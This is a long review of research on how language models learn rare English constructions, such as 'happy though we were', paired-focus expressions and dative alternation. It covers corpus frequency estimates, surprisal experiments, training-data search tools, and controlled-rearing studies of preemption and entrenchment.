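Random sampling works badly for something this rare. If 3 sentences in 10,000 contain the pattern, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will contain no examples about three times out of four. Potts therefore first ran a search meant to catch every example. It matched any word followed by "though" or "as" and at least one more word, except where the first word was "as", "even", "but" or "and". Most matches were irrelevant, so he read 1,000 of them from each of two corpora and marked the real examples. Multiplying the share of real examples by the total number of matches gives an estimate of how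 many each corpus contains.

| | BookCorpusOpen (17,688 books) | C4 (web text) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 90,739,117 | 7,546,154,665 |
| Matches for the search | 5,814,960 | 540,516,902 |
| Real examples in 1,000 matches | 5 | 4 |
| Estimated total | 29,075 | 2,162,068 |
| Share of all sentences | 0.032% | 0.029% |

For comparison, Potts read 100 random C4 sentences and found a restrictive relative clause (like "who left early" in "the guests who left early") in 12 of them.

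The article reports the book estimate as 29,249 ± 761. That margin is too narrow for an estimate that depends on five sentences, since a sixth would have raised the total by about 5,800. To get the margin, Potts drew 100 of the 1,000 annotated matches at random, calculated an estimate from them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The printed margin is about the size of the uncertainty in the average of those 10,000 estimates, so it would shrink with more repetitions even if no more sentences were annotated.

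An ordinary 95% binomial interval is much wider. The figures below are a recalculation made for this reference, and Potts does not report them.

| | Real examples among the matches | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpusOpen | 0.16% to 1.16% | 0.010% to 0.075% |
| C4 | 0.11% to 1.02% | 0.008% to 0.073% |

The true rate in books could therefore be anywhere from a third of the estimate to more than twice the estimate. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so these counts do not show that the pattern is more common in books than on the web, although Potts reasonably expects it to be. They do show that relative clauses are much more common than the pattern in C4. The interval for the relative clause rate, 12 in 100, runs from about 6% to 20%, so even if the two rates are as close as the intervals allow, relative clauses are still more than 80 times as common.

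Someone could improve the frequency estimate without reading many thousands of matches. Potts later trained a classifier on 7,043 annotated sentences, 445 of them real examples of the construction, and it was highly accurate on held-out sentences. The classifier could sort all the matches into likely and unlikely examples, and a person could then check a sample from each group. Potts used it to find unusual examples and did not revise the frequency estimate.

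### What a speaker has encountered

Potts also estimated how often he had met the pattern by the age of 23, when Pullum issued the challenge. Published estimates of the language people encounter range from about 4.5 million words a year to 20 million for those who read a lot, or roughly 100 to 460 million words in 23 years. At 12 words per sentence and a rate of 0.03%, he would have met between 2,500 and 11,500 examples. With the wider interval for books, the range becomes roughly 900 to 29,000. These estimates may be too high for most people, because both corpora contain written text and the pattern is probably rarer in speech.

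Several thousand examples may be enough to learn that "though" and "as" allow the pattern, but they are unlikely to include the long-distance cases that interested Pullum. Potts searched more than 7.6 billion sentences and reports 58 examples that cross a finite clause boundary. The article's supplement lists one sentence twice and includes one example whose lower clause is not finite ("Guilty though I believe Mars to be"), which leaves 56. If the searches found most of the examples that exist, only about one in 39,000 instances of the pattern crosses a finite clause boundary, and a typical speaker has never encountered such a case. Three of the examples cross two finite clause boundaries, including "as sinister as I think this student thinks our meetings may be".

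Speakers nevertheless accept such sentences, and they would also accept one that crossed three finite clauses, although Potts found no examples of this. They have presumably never encountered "bad although it was" either, but they reject it. A learner who treated every unattested form as ungrammatical would wrongly reject the long-distance cases, while one who generalized freely would wrongly accept "bad although it was". Frequency alone therefore cannot explain why people accept some unattested forms and reject others.

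### Testing models on the pattern

To find out whether models make the same distinction, Potts tested Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus, the Pile. At a rate of 0.03%, the same as for people, the Pile would contain about 1.3 million examples of the pattern, over 100 times as many as Potts estimates a person has met.

Potts wrote 33 items, each in four versions, and measured surprisal just after the position of the gap. In this item, that is the surprisal of "with":

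| | Gap after "were" | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Happy though we were with the idea | *Happy though we were happy with the idea |
| No filler | *Though we were with the idea | Though we were happy with the idea |

As in the wh-licensing score, the filler should make "with" less surprising after a gap and more surprising where there is no gap. Potts tested "though", "as" and the "as happy as we were" variant. He also added "they said that we knew that" after the preposition to put the gap two finite clauses deeper.

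In the largest model, the filler lowered surprisal at the gap in every condition. Without a gap, the filler raised surprisal in the single-clause items, as it should, but lowered it in the multi-clause items. The smallest model to show this pattern has 410 million parameters. Its results show why the failure matters. The first two columns of numbers come from the supplement to Potts's article. The last column combines them into a wh-licensing score, which Potts does not calculate.

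| Item type | Effect of filler at a gap | Effect of filler without a gap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| though, single clause | −6.55 bits | +2.25 bits | 8.80 bits |
| as, single clause | −4.11 bits | +0.12 bits | 4.23 bits |
| as … as, single clause | −5.24 bits | +0.52 bits | 5.76 bits |
| though, multi-clause | −2.52 bits | −2.29 bits | 0.23 bits |
| as, multi-clause | −1.08 bits | −2.20 bits | −1.12 bits |
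| as … as, multi-clause | −2.45 bits | −2.10 bits | 0.35 bits |

In the multi-clause items, the filler made the next word easier to predict by about the same amount whether or not there was a gap. The improvement at the gap is therefore poor evidence that this model links the filler to the gap. A sentence that begins with "happy" may just make "with" more likely later. The 12-billion-parameter model has larger effects in the same directions, so its multi-clause results need the same caution.

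Potts points out two further problems with the items. The ungrammatical "Happy though we were happy" repeats a word, and a general tendency to avoid repetition could raise surprisal at the second "happy". But "Though we were with" is not yet ungrammatical at "with", since it could continue "with him in principle", and this would make the effect at the gap look smaller than it is.

A second experiment tested the choice of preposition. When a left-to-right model reaches "though", it has not yet processed enough of the sentence to identify the construction, so Potts used BERT, which can fill a blank from the words on both sides. Given "Tired __ they were, they pressed on", BERT should predict "though" or "as". In the single-clause versions of the 33 items, it ranked "as" first 30 times and "though" second 25 times. BERT gave "although" a very low probability in this position, but in ordinary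 sentences such as "__ they were tired" it gave "although" the highest probability of the prepositions tested. BERT had therefore learned something specific to the pattern. The preference was weaker with one added clause and had mostly disappeared with two, even though the rule is the same at any depth.

An anonymous reviewer suggested a way to test left-to-right models too. "The food smelled fresh though it was." is a complete sentence, but *"The food smelled fresh although it was." is not. The supplement reports ten such pairs. The full stop was less surprising in the "though" sentences than in the "although" sentences, by 3.25 bits in the smallest Pythia model and 2.09 bits in the largest. In control sentences that continued "it was very old", the differences were less than one bit. These results agree with BERT's, but a model could also produce them by learning that "though it was" often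 ends a sentence.

### General constraints and a few specific ones

Potts proposes that learners can acquire most of the pattern without encountering it. The proposal uses model-theoretic syntax, an approach in which a grammar is a set of constraints that every well-formed sentence must satisfy, as opposed to a set of rules for building sentences. Three constraints cover the main facts:

- A predicate position, such as the one after "were", may contain a gap. This is also true in "They are happier than we are" and "They wanted to run the race, and run the race they did".
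- A phrase at the front must match the category of the gap. The general logic is the same in other filler-gap dependencies, though the position before the preposition is nearly unique to this pattern.
- The preposition must be "though" or "as". This applies to this pattern only.

Under these constraints, learners who already know that a gap can be several clauses away from its filler can apply that knowledge to "happy though". But they must learn the restriction to "though" and "as" from examples of the pattern itself. Potts suggests that learners generalize cautiously here because many English constructions require particular prepositions, so a new preposition is unlikely to work.

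This would explain why speakers accept long-distance examples and reject "although", but the model tests do not show that it is correct. The Pythia models' training text contained perhaps a million direct examples, so the models could have learned the single-clause pattern from those. Shared knowledge should help most on the multi-clause items, but the results are weakest there. A more direct test would remove the pattern from the training text and leave the related constructions in place.

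### Finding constructions in word distributions

Counts also cannot show why a word appears where it does. In "It was so big that it fell over", "so" is necessary, whereas in "I was so happy that I was freed", "very" could replace it. A corpus contains both sentences but not the altered versions that would reveal the difference. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) use a language model to supply those altered versions. They work in construction grammar, a family of theories in which knowledge of language consists of pairings of form and meaning, from single idioms to abstract sentence patterns.

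Their model is RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT. They mask a word and record the probability the model gives to the original, which they call the word's global affinity. To find out which other words are responsible, they also mask a second word and measure the local affinity between the two, which is how much the prediction for the first word changes.

An earlier study reported that language models could not reliably distinguish three types of "so … that" sentence. In "so big that it fell over", the size causes the fall. In "so happy that I was freed", being freed causes the happiness, and in "so certain that I saw you", neither part causes the other. Only the first type requires "so". Rozner and colleagues classified a sentence as the first type if "so" had a global affinity above 0.78. This rule correctly classified 272 of 277 sentences, whereas the earlier study had trained classifiers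 on the internal states of larger models and reached at most 86.5%. The new result is slightly inflated because Rozner and colleagues relabeled or removed six sentences after inspecting the apparent errors, and they chose the threshold on the same data. However, the exact threshold mattered little, since any value between 0.6 and 0.9 gave nearly perfect separation.

They then tested sentences with more than one "that", such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". Here "so" belongs with the second "that", which introduces the result. In all 31 sentences, "so" had its highest local affinity with the correct "that", even in one with five instances of "that".

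Masking can also test a position that many different words can fill. In "The better your distribution, the more constructions it will encode", each half needs a comparative. When the researchers masked the comparatives in 54 such sentences, other comparatives received at least 99% of the probability they examined in 98 of 99 cases. These predictions show that the model treats comparatives as a class, whereas a count of attested phrases could show only which ones had occurred.

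High affinity does not always indicate a construction. In a sentence about shopping, "hardware" and "hammer" each affect the model's prediction of the other because their meanings are related. Affinity can also be low where a fixed expression is present. RoBERTa predicts the band name "Green Day" well if the sentence mentions a band. If the sentence also mentions a concert, masking "band" makes almost no difference, because "concert" is enough to predict the name. Rozner and colleagues therefore regard affinity as partial evidence that a learner could use along with other cues.

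### Learning the form before the meaning

A model may learn where the words of a rare construction go without learning what the construction means. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* with four expressions they call paired-focus constructions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". In "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", "let alone" places the two rocks on a scale of difficulty and implies that the huge one is harder to lift.

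They estimated how common the constructions are by counting each string and then checking 100 occurrences from the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) by hand. The check matters because "much less" also occurs in phrases like "much less expensive". The counts are per billion tokens.

| String | Count in the Pile | Count in COCA | Real uses in the sample | Estimated real uses in COCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
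| let alone | 2,874 | 8,631 | 100% | 8,311 to 8,631 |
| much less | 5,521 | 13,184 | 44% | 4,570 to 7,089 |
| not to mention | 2,183 | 8,803 | 38% | 2,561 to 4,207 |
| never mind | 796 | 2,974 | 31% | 677 to 1,209 |

"Let alone" is the most frequent construction, although "much less" is the most frequent string. Counting only real uses could also matter for *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), which counts 765 occurrences of "much less" and 439 of "let alone" in the training text of a small model. If 44% of the "much less" occurrences are real uses there too, the text contains only about 340 of them, fewer than for "let alone".

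To test meaning, Scivetti and colleagues followed each example, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", with either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same sentence with "harder". General knowledge about rocks should make a model prefer "easier" even if it has not learned what "let alone" means. They therefore also measured the preference after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which implies no scale. A model got an item right if its preference for "easier" was stronger after "let alone". The tests of form used ungrammatical changes, such as removing the negation to give *"I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". Guessing would give 50% on both kinds of test.

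Of the 36 models tested, the Pythia family is the most useful for separating the effect of frequency from that of model size, because all its members were trained on the same text.

| Pythia model (parameters) | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.7% | 51.1% |
| 160 million | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| 410 million | 99.4% | 52.0% |
| 1 billion | 97.5% | 71.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 96.7% | 56.9% |
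| 2.8 billion | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| 6.9 billion | 98.6% | 82.3% |
| 12 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |

Every model had the same number of examples available, yet accuracy on meaning ranged from well below chance to nearly perfect. Frequency in the training text limits the direct evidence, but models differ in how much they learn from it. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since a masked model from the Ettin family reached 93.3% with only 400 million parameters. No model trained on a human-scale amount of text scored above chance on meaning.

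Saved copies of the largest Pythia model from different stages of training showed the same order. Accuracy on form peaked early, and accuracy on meaning rose much later. The gains in accuracy on meaning correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on a separate test of physical relations between objects, which fits the idea that understanding "let alone" depends on knowing what makes things hard to lift. "Let alone" also improved earlier than the other three constructions. It is the most frequent and least ambiguous of the four, but four constructions are too few to establish that frequency was the reason.

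Scivetti and colleagues warn against concluding that models learn form and meaning separately. Their form tests involve different parts of grammar from their meaning tests and may be easier. An earlier version of the meaning test used pairs with no natural scale, such as an orange crate and a green crate, and the small model they tried it on failed. The revised items gave better results, so further improvements might reveal understanding in smaller models or earlier in training.

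### Searching the training text

Potts had to extrapolate from other corpora to the Pile, but researchers can now search some training sets directly. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced an index for finding every occurrence of an exact string in corpora of over a trillion tokens, and its creators host a public search page for the Pile, C4 and two other collections. The index is a suffix array, a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the software can find and count them without reading the whole corpus. Scivetti and colleagues used Infini-gram for their counts. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a later version with a different kind of index.

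The same index can also predict text. The program finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding words that occurs in the corpus and looks at what came next there. On text written by people, it predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a conventional model that uses only a few preceding words. A fair amount of ordinary text is predictable from exact repetition, which is a reason to check whether a test sentence, or most of it, occurs in the training data.

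*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that works backward from a model's output to its training text. It covers the OLMo models, whose developer, Ai2, can search their full training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the program starts at each word of the output and looks for the longest match in the training data, then discards any match contained in a longer one. In one output, a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, a matching stretch was "performing at a young age and gained".

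Exact matching suits fixed phrases better than grammatical patterns. A search for "happy though we were" will not find "tired though she was", although both are equally good examples of the construction. Renamed variables cause the same problem in code. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well at tracing 7-token passages back to their source, but did much worse than the study's own tool on passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many documents. To find a construction, researchers still need a search with open positions, like Potts's, and someone to read the results.

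### Which sentences taught the model

Even a perfect count would leave open which sentences a model learned from. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, approach this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one sentence were missing from its training text. Retraining the model once for every sentence would be impossibly slow, so the method uses an approximation:

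f(without sentence i) − f ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here f measures how badly the model does on a set of minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how the error on sentence i changes with each of the model's parameters, and q does the same for f. If the two vectors point in similar directions, parameter changes that help the model predict sentence i also help it with the minimal pairs. The matrix H describes the curvature of the overall training error, which determines how far the parameters would move.

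Dai and colleagues trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 phenomena from BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they ranked all the training sentences by influence, adjusting the ranking so that a few unusual sentences didn't dominate. They used grammatical filters to set aside direct examples of the phenomenon and treated the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences as indirect evidence. One BLiMP pair tests "themselves" against "itself" after a subject that contains a relative clause ("patients who can sell some couch"). The indirect evidence for it included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but no relative clause.

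Direct examples were more common among the influential sentences than in the corpus as a whole, but they made up at most 34% of the top 60,000 for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%. To check whether the indirect evidence mattered, the researchers removed it and retrained each model from the same starting point. For all 15 phenomena and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

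Shared vocabulary does not explain this, since removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test items hurt performance less. Grammatical similarity is a better explanation, because the indirect evidence met the structural conditions in the filters a median of 4.7 times as often as the random sentences did. This supports Potts's general idea that learners build knowledge of one construction partly from others, although the "happy though we were" construction was not tested.

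For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them also did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so this does not show that models learn more from a typical indirect sentence than from a typical direct one.

Nobody checked a sample by hand, so some of what was counted as indirect evidence may also be direct evidence that the filters missed. The largest drops were generally for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where removing sentences may only have shifted the models' preference for the wording of BLiMP's templates. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million parameters each for this check, and could not have done the same with much larger models.

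## Training models on altered text

To find out what a model learns from sentences containing a certain construction, researchers can remove or rewrite all such sentences in a corpus, train a new model from scratch on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original text. They test both models on the same sentences, which appear in neither text. Because the researchers chose how the two texts differ, a difference in scores is evidence of cause and effect, which a corpus count cannot provide. This method is called "controlled rearing" or "filtered corpus training".

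The comparison works only if the models are otherwise alike. Removing sentences leaves less text, so Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, repeated other sentences until every model received the same number of tokens. Training also starts from random parameter values, so two models can score differently even after training on identical text. Researchers therefore train several models on each version, and some, like Dai and colleagues, also start matched models from the same values and present sentences in the same order. Many studies include a control model trained on text with unrelated sentences removed, to measure how much of a drop in score comes from losing text in general.

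### Learning a construction without examples

Misra and Mahowald studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" does not normally go with a plural noun. They searched BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words, which is about as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. They found 2,448 of these phrases among its 11.5 million utterances. They trained models on the corpus with and without the utterances containing these phrases, then tested the models on about 2,000 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model got an example right only if the phrase had a higher SLOR than all four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

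Accuracy was about 70% for models trained on the full text and 47% for models trained without the construction. Both are well above chance, since random scoring would rank the well-formed phrase first out of five 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent, but all four involve the same well-formed phrase. Two simple models, one predicting each word from the previous word and the other from the previous three, got every example wrong.

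The researchers then also removed related phrases, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", where a plural measure behaves like a singular. Scores for the unseen construction fell further, and they fell by more than when the researchers instead removed a larger number of random utterances. Removing the related phrases had much less effect when the text still contained the construction. Some of the models' knowledge may be quite shallow, though. In this corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numerals do, and evening out that difference also lowered the scores.

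In 2024 Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues extended the method to 15 phenomena from BLiMP. For example, they removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet", and tested whether models still handled such sentences. Jumelet reports that the removals had little effect on the models' grammaticality judgments. For three of the phenomena, however, the filter removed the construction only where it occurred with words from the test. The models still saw the construction with other words, so those three results show only that they can extend it to new words.

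Models do not always generalize this well. The network that Lan and colleagues retrained did badly on parasitic gaps until they added examples of them to the training data. In 2024, Katherine Howitt and colleagues added examples of a filler-gap construction and found that the benefit did not transfer to other filler-gap constructions. Dai and colleagues list both results among the failures to generalize.

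### Direct and indirect evidence for a preference

Altered training text can also show where a preference between two acceptable forms comes from. Verbs of giving usually allow both a double-object form ("gave the dog a bone") and a prepositional form ("gave a bone to the dog"), a pattern called the dative alternation. People tend to put the shorter phrase first, so they prefer "gave it to the boy who signed up for class" over "gave the boy who signed up for class it".

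A model could learn this from dative sentences or from a general tendency in English to put short phrases before long ones. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by training models on several versions of an 88-million-word corpus. They measured how strongly each model preferred the double-object form in 2,000 sentence pairs, and how this preference varied with the length of the recipient ("the dog") relative to the thing given ("a bone"). Negative values in the table mean the model tends to put the shorter phrase first.

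| Datives in the training text | Correlation with length | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| As they naturally occur | −0.43 | −0.174 |
| Each one in both forms | −0.33 | −0.081 |
| None | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| None, and no similar verb phrases | −0.22 | −0.056 |
| Each one in the opposite form | 0.03 | −0.012 |

All the slopes except the last are statistically significant. The preference remained when models were trained without datives, and even without similar phrases such as "sprayed the paint on the wall", so some of it must come from the rest of the language. But the slope without datives is little more than a quarter of the original, which suggests that most of the preference's strength comes from direct evidence. Surprisingly, the effect was stronger when the training text included balanced datives, which show no preference, than when it included none. Perhaps a model must learn the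 two forms reasonably well before a general preference can affect its choice between them.

Yao and colleagues then took the text without datives or similar phrases and reordered every sentence by the length of its parts. Training on short-first text produced a short-first preference in datives (a slope of −0.064). Random order and long-first order produced no significant preference, and long-first order with the head of each phrase at the end produced a long-first preference (0.055). The long-first models predicted their own kind of text better than the random-order models predicted theirs, yet had a weaker short-first preference, so weaker learning from text that was no longer English does not explain the pattern.

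### What filters miss and what else they change

A filter meant to remove every example of a construction usually misses some. When Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 of the remaining utterances by hand, they found one dative, "they gave the poor professor divers and sundry medicines". The software had misread "professor divers" as a compound noun. They estimated from this that about 2,250 datives remained, and added the same number in the opposite form to offset them. They call 2,250 a conservative upper bound, but an ordinary 95% interval, recalculated for this reference, extends to about 12,500. The true number may be lower because the check left out very short utterances, which probably contain fewer datives.

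Misra and Mahowald tested whether a few hundred missed examples could affect the models' accuracy. They replaced 300 phrases with scrambled versions, such as "five beautiful a days", and the models did hardly any better on the scrambled order than before. The 47% accuracy without the construction is therefore unlikely to come from examples that the filter missed.

A broader filter misses fewer examples but removes more unrelated sentences. The dative filter, for instance, also matched "burning it to the ground", which is not a dative. Even a perfect filter changes other statistics, since removing all datives also removes many uses of "give". These side effects can be small. When Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence for one phenomenon, accuracy on the other phenomena fell by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

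Most of these studies use models with roughly 100 million parameters, and it is unclear how far the results apply to larger ones. Dai and colleagues cite one study in which training data affected small and large models similarly, and another in which the sentences that most influenced larger models shared fewer words with the test.

### Why learners avoid forms they never hear

English speakers say "gave the library the books" but not *"donated the library the books". "Boil" can mean to make something boil, but "laugh" cannot mean to make someone laugh. Children sometimes say things like *"Mom laughed the baby" and later stop, although adults rarely correct such errors systematically. They must somehow learn that a form is unacceptable and not just one they haven't heard yet.

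Cara Leong and Tal Linzen altered training text to study one such restriction, on which verbs can appear in the passive. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, point out that Leong and Linzen did not distinguish between two kinds of evidence a learner might use.

In preemption, a competing form with nearly the same meaning blocks the unheard one. Someone who keeps hearing "donated the books to the library" in situations where "donated the library the books" would also have served infers that the second form is wrong. In entrenchment, all uses of the verb count, including "They donated generously". The more often a learner hears "donate" without ever hearing it in the double-object form, the less acceptable that form becomes. The two proposals predict different results if researchers alter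 the text a learner receives:

| Change to the text | Preemption predicts that the unheard form becomes | Entrenchment predicts that the unheard form becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add uses of the competing form | less acceptable | less acceptable |
| Add other uses of the verb | no different | less acceptable |
| Replace the competing form with other uses of the verb | more acceptable | no different |

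Researchers have had difficulty separating entrenchment from preemption in experiments with people, because uses of the competing form also count toward the verb's total frequency. Guo, Wu and Yiu summarize the conflicting results in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026). One study from 2015 found entrenchment but no preemption, and a reanalysis from 2018 found that both effects were reliable but hard to tell apart. Five more recent experiments used artificial languages, so the researchers controlled everything participants heard. All five supported preemption, and three found no effect of entrenchment.

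### Evidence from frequency and fine-tuning

In a May 2026 study, Guo and colleagues tested 14 existing base models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 120 combinations of verbs and constructions, including 80 dative verbs. For each verb, they took the surprisal per word of the less common form and subtracted the surprisal per word of the more common form. In Llama 2 7B, the difference averaged 2.41 bits for dative verbs that strongly favor one form and 0.33 bits for verbs that use both about equally. These differences correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences.

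They measured preemption as the proportion of a verb's relevant uses that have the more common form, and entrenchment as the logarithm of the verb's total frequency. When they controlled each measure for the other, preemption predicted the models' surprisal differences much better than entrenchment did (partial correlations of 0.72 and 0.24).

That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the preemption measure depends as much on how rare the less common form is as on how common its competitor is. If "donate" occurs 95 times in the prepositional form and five times in the double-object form, a model that simply reproduced these proportions would make the double-object form 19 times less probable (about 4.2 bits), even if the prepositional form blocked nothing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They add that the same measure predicts human judgments, while total frequency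 hardly does (partial correlations of 0.58 and 0.12), but this does not show that the competing form causes the restriction.

They also fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences per condition, and repeated this with five random seeds. Ten target verbs had a moderate preference for the prepositional form. The table gives the change in the surprisal difference between the two forms.

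| Fine-tuning text | Change in bits per word |
|---|---|
| Prepositional form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Double-object form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control verbs, balanced text | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues argue that if the model merely tracked frequency, tripling either form would have effects of about the same size in opposite directions. They take the larger effect of tripling the prepositional form as a sign of preemption. They concede that GPT-2 already favored the prepositional form before fine-tuning, so the two changes had different starting points. Tripling the double-object form also had a smaller effect than making the two forms equally frequent, even though it should usually raise that form's share at least as much.

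The surprisal difference itself is a more serious problem, as Wang and colleagues point out. Extra training on the prepositional form makes that form less surprising, which increases the difference even if nothing happens to the double-object form. With invented numbers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *donated the library the books | 6.0 bits | 5.8 bits |
| donated the books to the library | 5.0 bits | 4.1 bits |
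| Difference | 1.0 bits | 1.7 bits |

By this measure, blocking has become stronger, even though the model now assigns the unacceptable form a higher probability than before. The experiment therefore shows that a model's relative preference still responds to frequency after its original training. It cannot show how the model first came to avoid the form, because GPT-2 had already learned its preferences by then.

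### Removing the competing form

In a study published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues trained 115-million-parameter models from scratch on 26 million words of English conversation between children and caregivers. They studied six verbs that do not normally take an object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". They measured only the surprisal of the unacceptable form, such as *"Tommy laughed Mary", whose competitor is "Tommy made Mary laugh".

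For each verb, they prepared two versions of the text. For "laugh", they removed all sentences like "made Mary laugh" from one version and an equal number of other uses of "laugh" from the other. The verb was equally frequent in both, so only the kind of evidence differed. According to preemption, *"Tommy laughed Mary" should be more probable in models trained without the competing form.

For most of the verbs, the unacceptable form was less probable in those models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat "made Mary laugh" as evidence for "laughed Mary", because many other verbs allow both patterns, as in "boiled the water" and "got the water to boil". They found further support by testing models during training, immediately before and after a batch of text containing the competing form. When that form became more probable, the unacceptable one generally did too, whereas under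 preemption it should have become less probable.

In another comparison, the researchers removed the competing form for all verbs at once, 7,452 uses in all. Models trained on this text gave the unacceptable sentences somewhat higher probability than models trained on text with other uses removed. The effect was weak, but it remained for most of the verbs when the researchers removed the competing form only from verbs that normally take no object. Any blocking seems to accumulate across verbs, while theories of preemption usually describe it as specific to each verb.

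The results for individual verbs can depend on very few sentences. The competing form occurred 1,295 times with "go" but only 99 times with "laugh" and 15 times with "smile". When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without reducing words to their base forms and with a different tokenizer, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" reversed. Because they removed the same number of uses from both versions of the text, their design can test only whether the competing form has a special role, not whether entrenchment occurs.

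When Wang and colleagues analyzed their own models with the measure that Guo and colleagues used, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption after all. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the conclusion drawn from the same models, and it probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. It may not explain all of it, because the studies also differ in training method and in the constructions they altered.

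### Extending a restriction to new words

In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (June 2026) studied preemption without changing any training text. Some English adjectives beginning with "a-", such as "asleep" and "afraid", sound odd before a noun. People say "the cat that is asleep" and avoid *"the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. In an earlier experiment, people partly extended this restriction to invented adjectives.

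Bonial and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences like "The asneld cat purred" and "The cat that was asneld purred", including pairs with invented words of other shapes, such as "blelming". The table shows how often people or models put the adjective before the noun. The people produced their own sentences, while these three models chose between the two sentences in each pair.

| | Familiar a- adjectives | Familiar synonyms | Invented a- adjectives | Other invented adjectives |
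|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |

The models avoided putting familiar adjectives like "asleep" before a noun, but extended this restriction to invented words weakly or not at all. When asked, they identified which invented words belonged with these adjectives nearly 100% of the time, so a failure to detect the resemblance does not explain the result.

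The models were better at coercion, in which a word takes on a meaning that suits its context. After a few sentences that established an invented word as the name of a container, "sipped the glempkit" should mean drinking its contents. In 94% of cases, people preferred such sentences to ones that treat a substance as a container. The models did so in 49% to 85% of cases, and the smallest were mostly near chance.

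Bonial and colleagues conclude that models coerce but do not preempt. Their experiment does not directly contradict Guo and colleagues, who tested verbs that the models had encountered many times. A model could learn that "asleep" rarely comes before a noun without applying this to a word it has never encountered. The experiment also does not show why models avoid "the asleep cat", because nobody removed "the cat is asleep" from the models' training text. In a later version of their paper, they say that Wang and colleagues' results converge with theirs. The agreement is partial, because Wang and colleagues found a preemption effect only across many verbs together, while Bonial and colleagues found little sign of a restriction extending across a group of words.

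Together, these studies show that models avoid many familiar forms that speakers reject, but they do not yet show that exposure to a competing form with a particular verb causes the avoidance.

### Changing the whole grammar

Researchers can also rewrite an entire corpus using different grammatical rules to find out which kinds of language a network learns most easily. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (October 2026), Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld did this with action nominals, phrases that express an event as a noun, such as "John's destruction of the city". They converted English sentences into representations of their meaning and used computational grammars to express the same meanings in 96 artificial languages. In one of these, "I eat an apple" becomes "I eats appleca", where "-ca" marks the object. They trained three models from scratch on about 4.1 million sentences in each language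 and tested them on minimal pairs for 34 grammatical phenomena. The models averaged 88.4% accuracy.

The languages differed in word order and in which noun they marked. Nominative-accusative languages mark the object of a transitive verb, while ergative-absolutive languages mark its subject. The table compares the models' accuracy with the number of natural languages of each type in a published sample.

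| Word order | Accuracy, object marked | Accuracy, subject marked | Natural languages, object marked | Natural languages, subject marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object | 94.1% | 89.3% | 9 | 1 |
| Subject-object-verb | 87.0% | 84.6% | 29 | 16 |
| Verb-object-subject | 86.2% | 89.0% | 1 | 2 |

For each word order, the type that models learned better is also more common, although three verb-initial languages are too few to draw a conclusion from. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that a language is easier to learn when its transitive and intransitive sentences begin alike. For example, when a subject-verb-object language marks the object, both kinds of sentence start with an unmarked noun followed by a verb.

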